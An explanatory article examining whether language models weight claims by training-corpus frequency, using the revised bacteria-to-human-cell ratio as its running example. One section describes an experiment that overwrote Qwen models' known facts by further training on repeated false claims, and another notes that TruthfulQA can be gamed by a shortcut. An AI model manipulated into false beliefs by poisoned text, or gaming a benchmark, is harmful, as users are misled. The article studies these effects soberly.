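# Should language models weigh claims by how often they appear in the training corpus?

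## What it means for a model to weigh a claim

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, a piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, called its training corpus. Some claims appear in the corpus hundreds of thousands of times and others once or twice, but how often a claim appears has no fixed connection with whether it is true. Whether models should give more weight to claims that appear more often is partly an engineering question and partly a question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and evidence.

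For decades, the usual estimate was that bacteria in the human body outnumber the body's own cells by ten to one. The US National Institutes of Health gave that ratio in a June 2012 press release, and researchers repeated it in journals, books and TED talks, as *Can hypothesis‐driven research survive the sequence‐data deluge?* recounts. *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) reports that every paper on gut bacteria that gave a reference for its bacterial count led back to a single one-sentence estimate from 1972. That estimate multiplied 100 billion bacteria per gram of gut contents by a gut capacity of one litre, or about a kilogram, to get 100 trillion bacteria. Dividing that by a round figure of 10 trillion human cells gives the ten-to-one ratio.

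Only the colon holds bacteria at anything like that density, and its contents come to about 0.4 litres. From measured densities and volumes, Sender and colleagues estimated 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, with an uncertainty of 25%. The ratio also depends on which human cells are counted. Almost nine-tenths of them have no nucleus (most are red blood cells), and excluding those brings the ratio back to about ten to one. With all human cells counted, as is usual, a reader in 2016 who went by the number of documents would have answered "ten to one", although the measurements supported "about equal". The revised figure was then a well-supported minority hypothesis, meaning a claim that few sources assert but that has substantial independent evidence behind it.

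### How a model comes by its text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, $t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, $P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$. In training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to give that token a higher probability next time. If the words "bacteria outnumber our own cells by" occur a hundred times in the corpus and "ten" follows in ninety of them, a model scores best on those passages by giving "ten" a probability of 0.9, whether or not the claim is true.

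Real text seldom repeats a phrase exactly, so a model predicts well only if what it learns from one wording helps it with another. This is how a model can learn facts by learning to predict words. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe pretraining as learning about language and the world by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text.

Pretraining is one of several stages in developing a language model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect and clean the text, removing duplicates and harmful material. Pretraining then produces a "base model", which does little more than continue text. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward strengthens the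 tendencies that led to good ones. The reward may reflect the preferences of human raters or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

Most developers disclose little about their corpora, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's corpus in full. Web pages supply 76.1% of its 5.93 trillion tokens, academic documents 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Exact copies made up 67% of the original web collection, and removing copies and near-copies reduced it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Ettinger and colleagues regard the number of duplicates as a weak sign of a document's quality, but they chose to remove the repetition, score the remaining pages for quality, and repeat the best ones. In one example, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. The scores come from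 a classifier trained on explanatory answers and chatbot conversations, so they measure how closely a page resembles that kind of writing, not how accurate it is.

How often a claim appears in a corpus depends on both the people who wrote about it and the decisions of those who prepared the text.

### Mentions, believers and evidence

"How often a claim appears" most literally means its corpus frequency, the number or share of training documents that contain it. People who call a claim popular usually mean that many people hold it, which can be very different from its corpus frequency. For example, one press office can put a sentence on a thousand websites, and a hundred thousand readers can believe it without publishing anything.

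Someone who wanted the right ratio of bacteria to human cells would care more about how many independent lines of evidence support each answer than about how often it appears. Lines of evidence are independent, roughly, if the errors in one do not come from copying another or from a shared origin. The old ratio's figure of 100 trillion bacteria had one line of evidence, the multiplication of two round numbers. Sender and colleagues used fourteen published measurements of bacterial density, dating from 1966 to 2008. For the volume of the colon, they used MRI scans, X-ray measurements and postmortem examinations.

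Even a count of fourteen somewhat overstates the evidence. All fourteen studies counted bacteria in stool, so if stool differs in density from the contents of the colon, they all share the same error. Sender and colleagues call this the biggest gap in their knowledge. Counting lines of evidence therefore takes judgement that counting documents does not, which is part of the appeal of counting documents.

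While counting human cells, Sender and colleagues came across another ten-to-one convention, the supposed ratio of glial cells (the brain's supporting cells) to neurons. A later analysis had already lowered that estimate to about one to one.

A text can also mention a claim without asserting it. Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce both distinguished a proposition from what a speaker does with it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Assertion*). One can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about the same proposition. Someone who says "if bacteria outnumber our cells ten to one, we are mostly bacteria" has not committed herself on the ratio. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) say the difference is what the speaker vouches for. To assert something is to present oneself as believing it, whereas a pupil who reads "The side gate is closed" off a worksheet does not vouch that it is closed.

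Writers often state claims they don't endorse. The 2025 review *All That Glitters Ain’t Gold* states the ten-to-one ratio in order to reject it. A 2022 review of liver cancer, *Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, gives the tenfold figure and, two sentences later, the revised one. *Can hypothesis-driven research survive the sequence-data deluge?* puts the ratio into a mocking conversation between invented characters, one of whom finds it "ridiculous and nonsensical" but likes it anyway because it will bring in grants. A program that searched a corpus for the ratio would count all of these as occurrences. A high count therefore shows that writers often mention a claim, but not how many of them believe it.

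### When a model treats a claim as credible

"Weigh" in the title question is also ambiguous. On one reading, a model favours a claim if it gives the sentence a high probability. This is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each given the tokens before it. It shrinks with nearly every added word and varies with phrasing and subject. "Once upon a time there was a king" gets a high probability, but nobody would take this for a view about kings. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that such probabilities measure how likely a token is to appear in a text, while strength of belief applies to a proposition, which is closer to what a whole sentence claims.

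Philosophers' word for strength of belief is credence: the probability that a person or a model assigns to a claim being true. The obvious way to find out a model's credence is to ask, and Hofweber and colleagues build a definition out of this. Put the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and look at the probability the model gives to "yes" as the next token. That figure is too low, because the model might also agree by way of "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more", so they add up the probabilities of all the continuations that assent and call the sum $as(p)$. It is still too low, because some of the probability goes to evasions, such as a remark that an AI cannot discuss these matters. They therefore add up the continuations that dissent as well, $ds(p)$, and ignore everything else:

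$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

For example, a hypothetical model that gives 0.45 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and 0.40 to evasion has a credence of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. The definition covers only the belief that a model reveals by answering, and Hofweber and colleagues say it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more sceptical. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that even if models do have credences, the methods researchers use to measure them may give generally false results.

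Sentence probability can differ from credence, with one high and the other low. For example, a model might give a high probability to the familiar sentence "Bacteria outnumber human cells by ten to one" but answer "no" when asked whether it is true. Showing that repetition affects sentence probability would not by itself show that it affects credence.

A model's answer can also be shallow. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) uses "belief depth" for how far a claim behaves like something the model knows. The paper tests whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it internally in a way that resembles true statements. For example, a model might reply that bacteria and human cells are about equal in number, and then be asked what all those bacteria weigh. The revised count implies about 0.2 kilograms, since a gut bacterium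 weighs around five picograms, but older texts give one to three kilograms. If the model answers "two kilograms", it has repeated the new ratio without applying it. Its belief would also be shallow if it gave way as soon as a user objected that every textbook says ten to one.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single degree of belief from a model's responses to some prompts, then check how well it predicts the model's responses to others, including decisions such as whether to accept a bet. If it predicts them well, it is useful to speak of what the model believes. If the responses are inconsistent, the model may have only a collection of separate habits, with no single belief for corpus frequency to have influenced.

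### Three questions in one

"Should language models weigh claims by how often they appear?" mixes questions about what models do, about evidence and about design.

Researchers can test how models weigh claims by varying how often a claim occurs in the training text and measuring what changes. The result may depend on whether they measure the sentence's probability, the model's answer or the depth of the belief.

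Whether a claim's frequency is evidence for it is a separate question from how models behave, since a model might follow frequency closely where it is poor evidence or neglect it where it is good. If a thousand documents give the ratio of bacteria to human cells in the body as ten to one, their number is evidence for that ratio only if so many documents would have been less likely to give it if it were false. This is plausible when the writers have each looked into the matter. When they have copied a figure from 1972, or when a field has settled into premature consensus (agreement reached before the rival hypotheses have been tested enough to tell them apart), the thousandth document adds very little to the first.

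A natural aim for designers is truth-tracking, meaning that a model tends to believe a claim when it is true and to reject it when it is false. A model has to do both. One that sided with every unpopular claim would have been right about bacteria in 2016, but it would also have accepted many claims that are unpopular because they are wrong.

Pretraining alone does not make truth a model's aim, according to Hofweber and colleagues, because it trains the model only to predict text. A model can do that well with a false picture of the world. By that standard, a base model trained on the writing of 2015 would have made no mistake in giving the ratio of bacteria to human cells in the body as ten to one. They argue that truth can become an aim if developers deliberately select the corpus for truth (it is not enough that most of the text happens to be true), or if raters in post-training reward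 truthful answers. But they caution that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. A rater who learned the ten-to-one ratio at school would mark a more accurate answer wrong.

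## How repetition in training text turns into an answer

For each token in the training text, the training algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is near 1 and becomes large as the probability approaches 0. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to lower the average of these losses, called the cross-entropy. The effect of repetition on a model therefore depends on which probabilities minimize the cross-entropy.

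### Why a model copies the proportions in its text

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, each one token long. After the same run of words, a fraction $p$ of the documents continue with A and the rest with B. If the model gives A the probability $q$, its average loss at that point is

$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q} = 0$$

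This gives $p(1-q) = q(1-p)$, so $q = p$. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is a minimum. If 60% of the documents say A, the loss is about 0.67 when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. The loss rises to about 0.98 at a probability of 0.9 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, because 40% of the documents say B. With any number of answers, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the answers' shares in the text, regardless of which answer is true.

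Training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows a particular context in the training text. A passage that opens with "It is a myth that" continues differently from a school quiz, so a model that predicts well will give different probabilities after each. No real model reaches the minimum exactly. It has to generalise from similar contexts, which leaves room for other influences, such as a bias towards answers that are consistent with one another.

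The answer also depends on how consistently each claim is worded. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a case in which half the documents give the correct answer in one form and the other half give errors in $N$ different forms. A model that reproduces these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and $0.5/N$ to each error, so the correct answer is more likely than any single error purely because of its frequency. The same arithmetic can favour a falsehood. If 60% of documents state the truth in three different ways, 20% each, and the other 40% repeat a falsehood in the same words, the falsehood is the most likely continuation.

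### How decoding enlarges a majority

A trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate step called decoding picks the tokens. Developers usually control decoding with a setting called temperature, $T$, which changes each probability $q_i$ to

$$q_i' = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the formula squares them and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a 60/40 split becomes 0.36 against 0.16, or about 69/31. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

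| Temperature | Split of 60/40 | Split of 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100/0 | 100/0 |

These figures treat the whole answer as one token. In a longer answer, the adjustment applies at every token, so its effect on the whole answer is harder to calculate.

Under greedy decoding, a model can give an answer that most of the training text doesn't support. If the text splits 40/30/30 among three answers, the model gives the 40% answer every time, although 60% of the documents give a different one. A reader can't tell from the output whether the split was 51/49 or 99/1.

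### How often a fact must appear before a model recalls it

The derivation describes a model that has learned its text perfectly. Real models learn frequent facts much better than rare ones, as Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

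Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain why models do worse when fewer documents are relevant to a question, since people who had the background text did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. It did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that frequency is a cause of recall. The document counts are rough. In a sample of 300 documents that mentioned both names, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

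Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. In English, the model reached about 80% accuracy after an eighth of the training they examined and improved little after that. At the last checkpoint, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93.

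That number describes the average over many facts and is less informative about any one of them. Liu and colleagues tried to predict from frequency alone whether the model would recall each fact. The best cut-off for English, 108 documents, was right for 82% of facts, while the best cut-off for Spanish was right for only 60%. Many of the exceptions were facts that were rare in one language but common in English. The model had apparently transferred them from English, mostly where the answer was a name. Recall therefore depends on more than how often a particular string of words occurs.

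OLMo is a single model, and its design might have mattered. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models of four different designs on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer. They then gave each model a list of statements ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and so on for other cities) and took the one it scored as most probable as its answer. The models were right on 26% to 33% of facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and on 79% to 89% of more frequent facts. Within each design, the larger model did better on the rare facts but not reliably on the frequent ones.

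Much larger models still show the pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works. On preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32, it scored 0.43. Among 16 models of known size, size accounted for 42% of the variation in scores and the topic's frequency for another 18%. (The number of works on a topic is only a stand-in for its frequency in the training text, which Smith and colleagues could not inspect.)

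The weakest models filled gaps in their references with common names and titles. Asked about political science, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B listed a first author named Smith under all 24 topics.

### Not knowing a claim and disbelieving it

A model that fails to produce a fact may never have learned it, or may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. Neither failure means that the model judges the fact false. By the definition of credence given earlier, a model that disbelieves *p* would seldom assent when asked "Is it the case that *p*?", and most recall tests don't include that question.

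Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, separately, whether they could recall them. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing name, or the same passage followed by a direct question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered ordinary questions without reasoning first, they failed on a quarter to a third of all the facts.

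Rarity mainly affected whether models could retrieve the facts they had stored. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones, but it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. When reasoning models worked through the question before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. So a model that leaves out a little-known hypothesis may still have it stored, and a more specific question or more time to reason may bring it out.

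Models can also decline to answer when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on difficult factual questions. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% correctly. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4%, the lowest rate of any model tested, and declined or partly answered the rest.

Claims absent from a model's training text also affect it differently from claims that appeared there and that it can recognise as untrue. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) placed a hundred untrue statements before a question and presented them as correct. Some came from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others used made-up names ("The city of Norminsk is located in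 Jamoates"). Across 21 models, the statements with made-up names generally did more damage. With these in the prompt, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before.

A language model is usually more likely to reject a minority hypothesis on a disputed question than an obscure piece of trivia, because its training text keeps repeating a rival to the hypothesis. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2015 and contains no estimate that the body has roughly equal numbers of bacteria and human cells. If asked whether the numbers are about equal, the model would probably say "no", because it has learned that bacteria outnumber human cells ten to one.

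Frequency can also make a model keep giving a memorised answer when the prompt contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines prompts that state a false fact, such as that the capital of Poland is London. The more often the subject appears in the training text, the more likely models are to give the memorised answer, although this varies a good deal between model families. This tendency is useful when the prompt is false but a drawback when the prompt contains a correction. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of such errors, in which pretraining statistics favour a "shortcut" answer that appeared more often than the correct one, even though the evidence in the prompt supports the correct one.

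### Overwriting known facts: the "Layer of Truth" experiment

The studies of recall measured how well models learn true claims that appear more or less often. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) instead repeated false claims to models that already knew the facts. It put four of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, through continual pretraining, which is further training on new text by the same next-token method.

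The training text covered 52 entities chosen from a set of 212. Each had a true answer and a plausible false one. For example, the fastest animal is the cheetah or the tiger, the atomic number of gold is 79 or 78, and hockey players hit a puck or a ball. The team wrote each version as encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts, social media captions and academic prose, and also varied the form of the question. The full set of 212 entities had almost 148,000 texts, about 700 per entity. In separate runs, false versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the training text.

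Churina and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the two answers and classified its written replies as correct, false or ambiguous.

| False share of the further training text | How often the models preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and up to about 64% in the largest model |

As falsehoods became more common, the models moved from the right answer to the wrong one without becoming noticeably more undecided. Ambiguous replies mostly stayed between 25% and 35%.

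The results fit the derivation only loosely. A model that copied only the new text would have given the true and false answers equal probability at 50%, and at 90% it would have given the false answer every time under greedy decoding. The Qwen models kept the true answer more often than that, presumably because their original pretraining still influenced their answers. However, their answers shifted more on concrete, widely known facts than on specialised ones.

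A model's preferences often stayed level over many checkpoints and then moved quickly to the false answers. When the training text was all false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Some of the abruptness may come from the measure, which records only which answer is ahead and so doesn't show a lead slowly shrinking.

The depth of the new beliefs is less clear. Early in training, models that had picked up a false answer could give coherent explanations for it. One explanation stated that helium has four protons (it has two). Later, the models still gave the false answer, but their explanations broke down into loops and fragments, and they did much worse on a test of everyday reasoning. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that the training had rewritten the models' internal representations, but it could equally mean that the training was damaging the models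 in general. The models also gave fewer correct answers when asked in Russian, but those answers tended to become ambiguous, whereas in English the models settled on the false answer.

The experiment shows that repetition alone can displace a fact that a model has already learned. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, because the further training text contained only statements about these items, so "10%" meant 10% of all the text in that stage. In an ordinary corpus, even a widespread falsehood is a tiny part of the text and is mixed with other material on the same subject. Much of the text about cheetahs, for example, would be hard to reconcile with tigers being faster. Ordinary pretraining also starts with an untrained model, whereas this experiment introduced the falsehoods at the end of training. And because the runs varied the false share of a fixed amount of text, they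 cannot separate the effect of the share from that of the number of repetitions. Churina and colleagues call for tests on more varied text and say that how models above 7 billion weights behave is still an open question.

### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

Real corpora already contain popular falsehoods, so researchers can also look for them in a model's answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions about common human falsehoods, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. It uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution, so that the training objective encourages it. In an example from *DISCO* (2025), models asked which company makes "the objectively best razor a man can get" often answer "Gillette", probably because the training text repeats the company's slogan, even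 though most people don't believe it.

The best model in 2021, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These figures count "No comment" as truthful. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which the model gave 21% of the time and the person 87%.

Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model said something about glass reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The derivation suggests this result if the falsehoods are common in the training text, since a larger model fits that text more closely. Lin and colleagues also gave the models questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them. The larger models did better on these, which is evidence against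 odd phrasing as the cause.

The 58% does not measure GPT-3's general truthfulness, because Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by trying them on GPT-3 and discarding any that it consistently got right. They also used greedy decoding, so a misconception only slightly more probable than the alternatives would come out every time. Because GPT-3's training text is not public, they could not count how often each falsehood appeared in it, and the link to frequency is inferred from the pattern of answers.

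The TruthfulQA team's January 2025 update, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reports that the strongest model it tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Larger models no longer did worse, even among base models. But base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which the team takes as evidence that post-training makes models substantially more truthful.

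The test's format could account for some of the improvement. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The update therefore offers one true and one false answer, of similar length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on this version than on the old one, and the team concluded that the models had not been relying on the same shortcut. The higher scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because guessing is also easier with two options than with five. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that the true answers in the original data also tend to be longer and more hedged, and that a simple classifier could use this to pick them out.

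A model may score well on TruthfulQA and still have learned falsehoods that the test misses. In the "Layer of Truth" experiment, models mostly kept their TruthfulQA scores while learning the false claim that hockey players hit a ball.

TruthfulQA also leaves out the harder cases, where reference works have not yet corrected the misconception. Lin and colleagues supplied a source for every answer, often a Wikipedia page, so a model could do well by repeating what encyclopedias usually say. That would not have helped it in 2016 with the ratio of bacteria to human cells, which had just been revised.

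## What models pick up besides frequency: consistency, style and source

A model that only matched the proportions in its training text would give equal probability to two rival answers that appeared equally often in the same context. Real models also generalise from one passage to another, so they may favour an answer for reasons other than frequency. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested for this by training small models from scratch on mathematics in which correct and incorrect solutions were equally common.

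His main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors are random. Where the correct solution has $6x + 15 - 4x = 2x + 15$, the wrong one might have $2x + 11$, and the next problem's wrong solution has an unrelated error. In another version, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type use the same false rule, such as $a(b + c) = ab + c$.

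### Scoring an answer against every possible error

The simplest test would check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution or the wrong one. With random errors, the correct solution would score higher even if the model had no preference for correctness, because the different errors would split half of the probability between them. These problems allow 12 different errors on average, so each would get about 0.04, against 0.5 for the correct solution.

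Krestnikov therefore adds the errors up. His own program generated them, so he can list every wrong solution it could have produced for a problem and compute

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%. Counting only the one error that the corpus contains for each problem would have given 77.6%, so about two-thirds of the apparent preference for correct answers came from the splitting of probability among possible errors. A second corpus, which gave each problem a single solution, either right or wrong, produced a score of 59.4%.

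Correct solutions had no advantage over wrong ones that followed a consistent false rule. A model of the same size gave the correct solutions 48.8% of the probability. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities, but the figure was still only 49.3% on problems whose two solutions were equally long. Krestnikov got similar results with Wikipedia paragraphs. He replaced names by a fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo", and mixed the altered paragraphs half and half with originals. The models gave the higher probability to the original version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

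A model can work out a solution from the problem by applying a rule, whether the rule is correct or false, but it can't work out a random error. The models seem to have favoured whatever they could predict, including correct mathematics.

### What consistency does for a minority

A consistent false rule gives each problem only one wrong answer, so comparing it directly with the correct answer is fair. Krestnikov varied how common the false rule was. When it accounted for 60% of the text, a model with 3.5 million weights preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. That figure rose to 85% when the rule accounted for 70% of the text, and to 90% at 80%. A model that had learned its text perfectly would have preferred the more common answer every time, so the shortfall probably reflects the small model's imperfect learning.

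Correct answers did better against a majority of random errors. When the corpus had four random errors for every correct solution, correct solutions made up 20% of the text, but the 86-million-weight model gave them 36% of the probability (31% on problems whose solutions were of equal length). The rest was spread across many different errors, and the correct solution beat a single error in 76% of comparisons.

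So a minority hypothesis that always takes the same form can overtake a majority of claims that contradict one another, but its consistency gives it no advantage over a majority that agrees. In 2016, the only alternative to the revised ratio of bacteria to human cells was an older figure that thousands of documents stated in nearly identical terms. Documents that copy a figure agree at least as closely as documents that report independent measurements. The measurements may even look less consistent, because they seldom produce exactly the same number.

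The experiments also leave a good deal unexplained. Krestnikov doesn't know why models with 86 million weights preferred the correct answer 55.6% of the time over one consistent false rule, which added the same amount to a product and left the rest of the solution correct. On the main corpus, smaller models showed no preference for correct answers even over random errors, partly because small models assign too much probability to solutions that never appeared in their text. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights repeated the main contrast on a bigger corpus, preferring correct answers 54% to 57% of the time over random errors and 49% to 51% of the time over a consistent false rule.

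Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of his paper. The first was that models favour truth because it has a shorter description, so a more complicated false theory should lose more. His evidence was that going from one false rule to two raised how often correct answers won direct comparisons from 47% to 79%. But the summed share stayed at 48%, which shows that the rise came from splitting the errors between two rules. He also dropped the claims that consistent errors do better than the truth and that the preference for correct answers appears at every size. Compression is still in the title, but he now treats it only as the motivation for the experiments.

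Nearly all of this evidence comes from school mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. In ordinary text, claims also have to fit with claims about other subjects, which his main test leaves out. When he added steps that checked the consistent errors against another kind of problem, models preferred the correct solution in 60% to 71% of pairs. He did not measure the summed share in that test, so splitting may explain this result too. If the effect is real, it would help a minority hypothesis that fits well with established facts on related subjects.

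### False statements in the same document

A page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model can therefore predict the rest of a text better if it keeps track of whether the text has been truthful so far.

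They calculate the benefit for an artificial corpus in which each text makes two statements. With probability $\rho$, both statements are true, and otherwise both contain answers picked at random. If the number of possible answers is very large, recognising which kind of text it is reading lowers a model's loss on the second answer by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

Distinguishing true texts from false ones benefits a model most when half the texts are true, and not at all when all of them are. A small model learned to do this even when 99% of its training texts were true. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but its internal representations separated true texts from false ones only after about 7,500. At about that point, it also became less confident in a memorised answer when the statement before it was false.

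Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta trained on ordinary text, behaves similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real documents is weaker. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. Of the mentions labelled as certain either way, about 2.1% were "false", meaning the event certainly did not happen, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record what happened according to the article, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place adds a "false" mention without asserting anything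 false.

A further difficulty is that the true answer in the artificial corpus is, by definition, the one that appears most often for its subject. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the notion of truth that researchers have found inside trained models as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. A model that learned this notion could treat a careful revision as a run of falsehoods. Suppose a page reports that bacteria don't outnumber human cells ten to one, and that glial cells don't outnumber neurons ten to one. By the co-occurrence logic, the first correction would make the second less credible, because both contradict popular figures.

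### Groups of writers

The same idea can apply to writers instead of documents. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models group writers who share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call each group's shared profile a persona. On this account, a model infers from the prompt what sort of writer would be speaking and answers as that writer would, truthfully or not.

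Their main evidence comes from Alpaca, an early chat model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on other, factually unrelated ones. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Human raters judged 32% of answers truthful before training, 58% after training on true answers and 7% after training on false ones. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

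Learning facts about blood types doesn't teach a model about the weather, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training moved Alpaca from one persona to another. But many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so some of the improvement could come from learning to say "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers cut it to 31%.

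They tested the role of grouping more directly with invented arithmetic. Each equation in the training text had a named writer and an operator with a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some writers were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. The model then predicted that a new writer would be as accurate on an operator it had never seen that writer use as on the others. In another version, each writer was right about a different set of operators, and the model predicted that a writer who had been right about three operators would be wrong about the fourth, because the most similar writer was wrong about it.

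Scientists who are right about one disputed question aren't always right about others, so the supporters of a minority hypothesis may look more like the writers in the second version. If they share a style or a set of beliefs with writers who are usually wrong, a model that relies on personas would treat the hypothesis as less likely to be true. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on. By that definition, a text stating a correct hypothesis that most experts still rejected would not count as truthful.

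The model's internal state retained the answer it did not give. Just before the model answered, simple classifiers could recover the true answer from this state in 92% to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79% to 96%, whichever writer the prompt named. If larger models work the same way, a minority answer may remain available even when a model gives the popular one. However, this setting is much easier than real text, because a label names the writer of every equation and the true and false meanings are equally easy to compute.

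### A preference for formal writing

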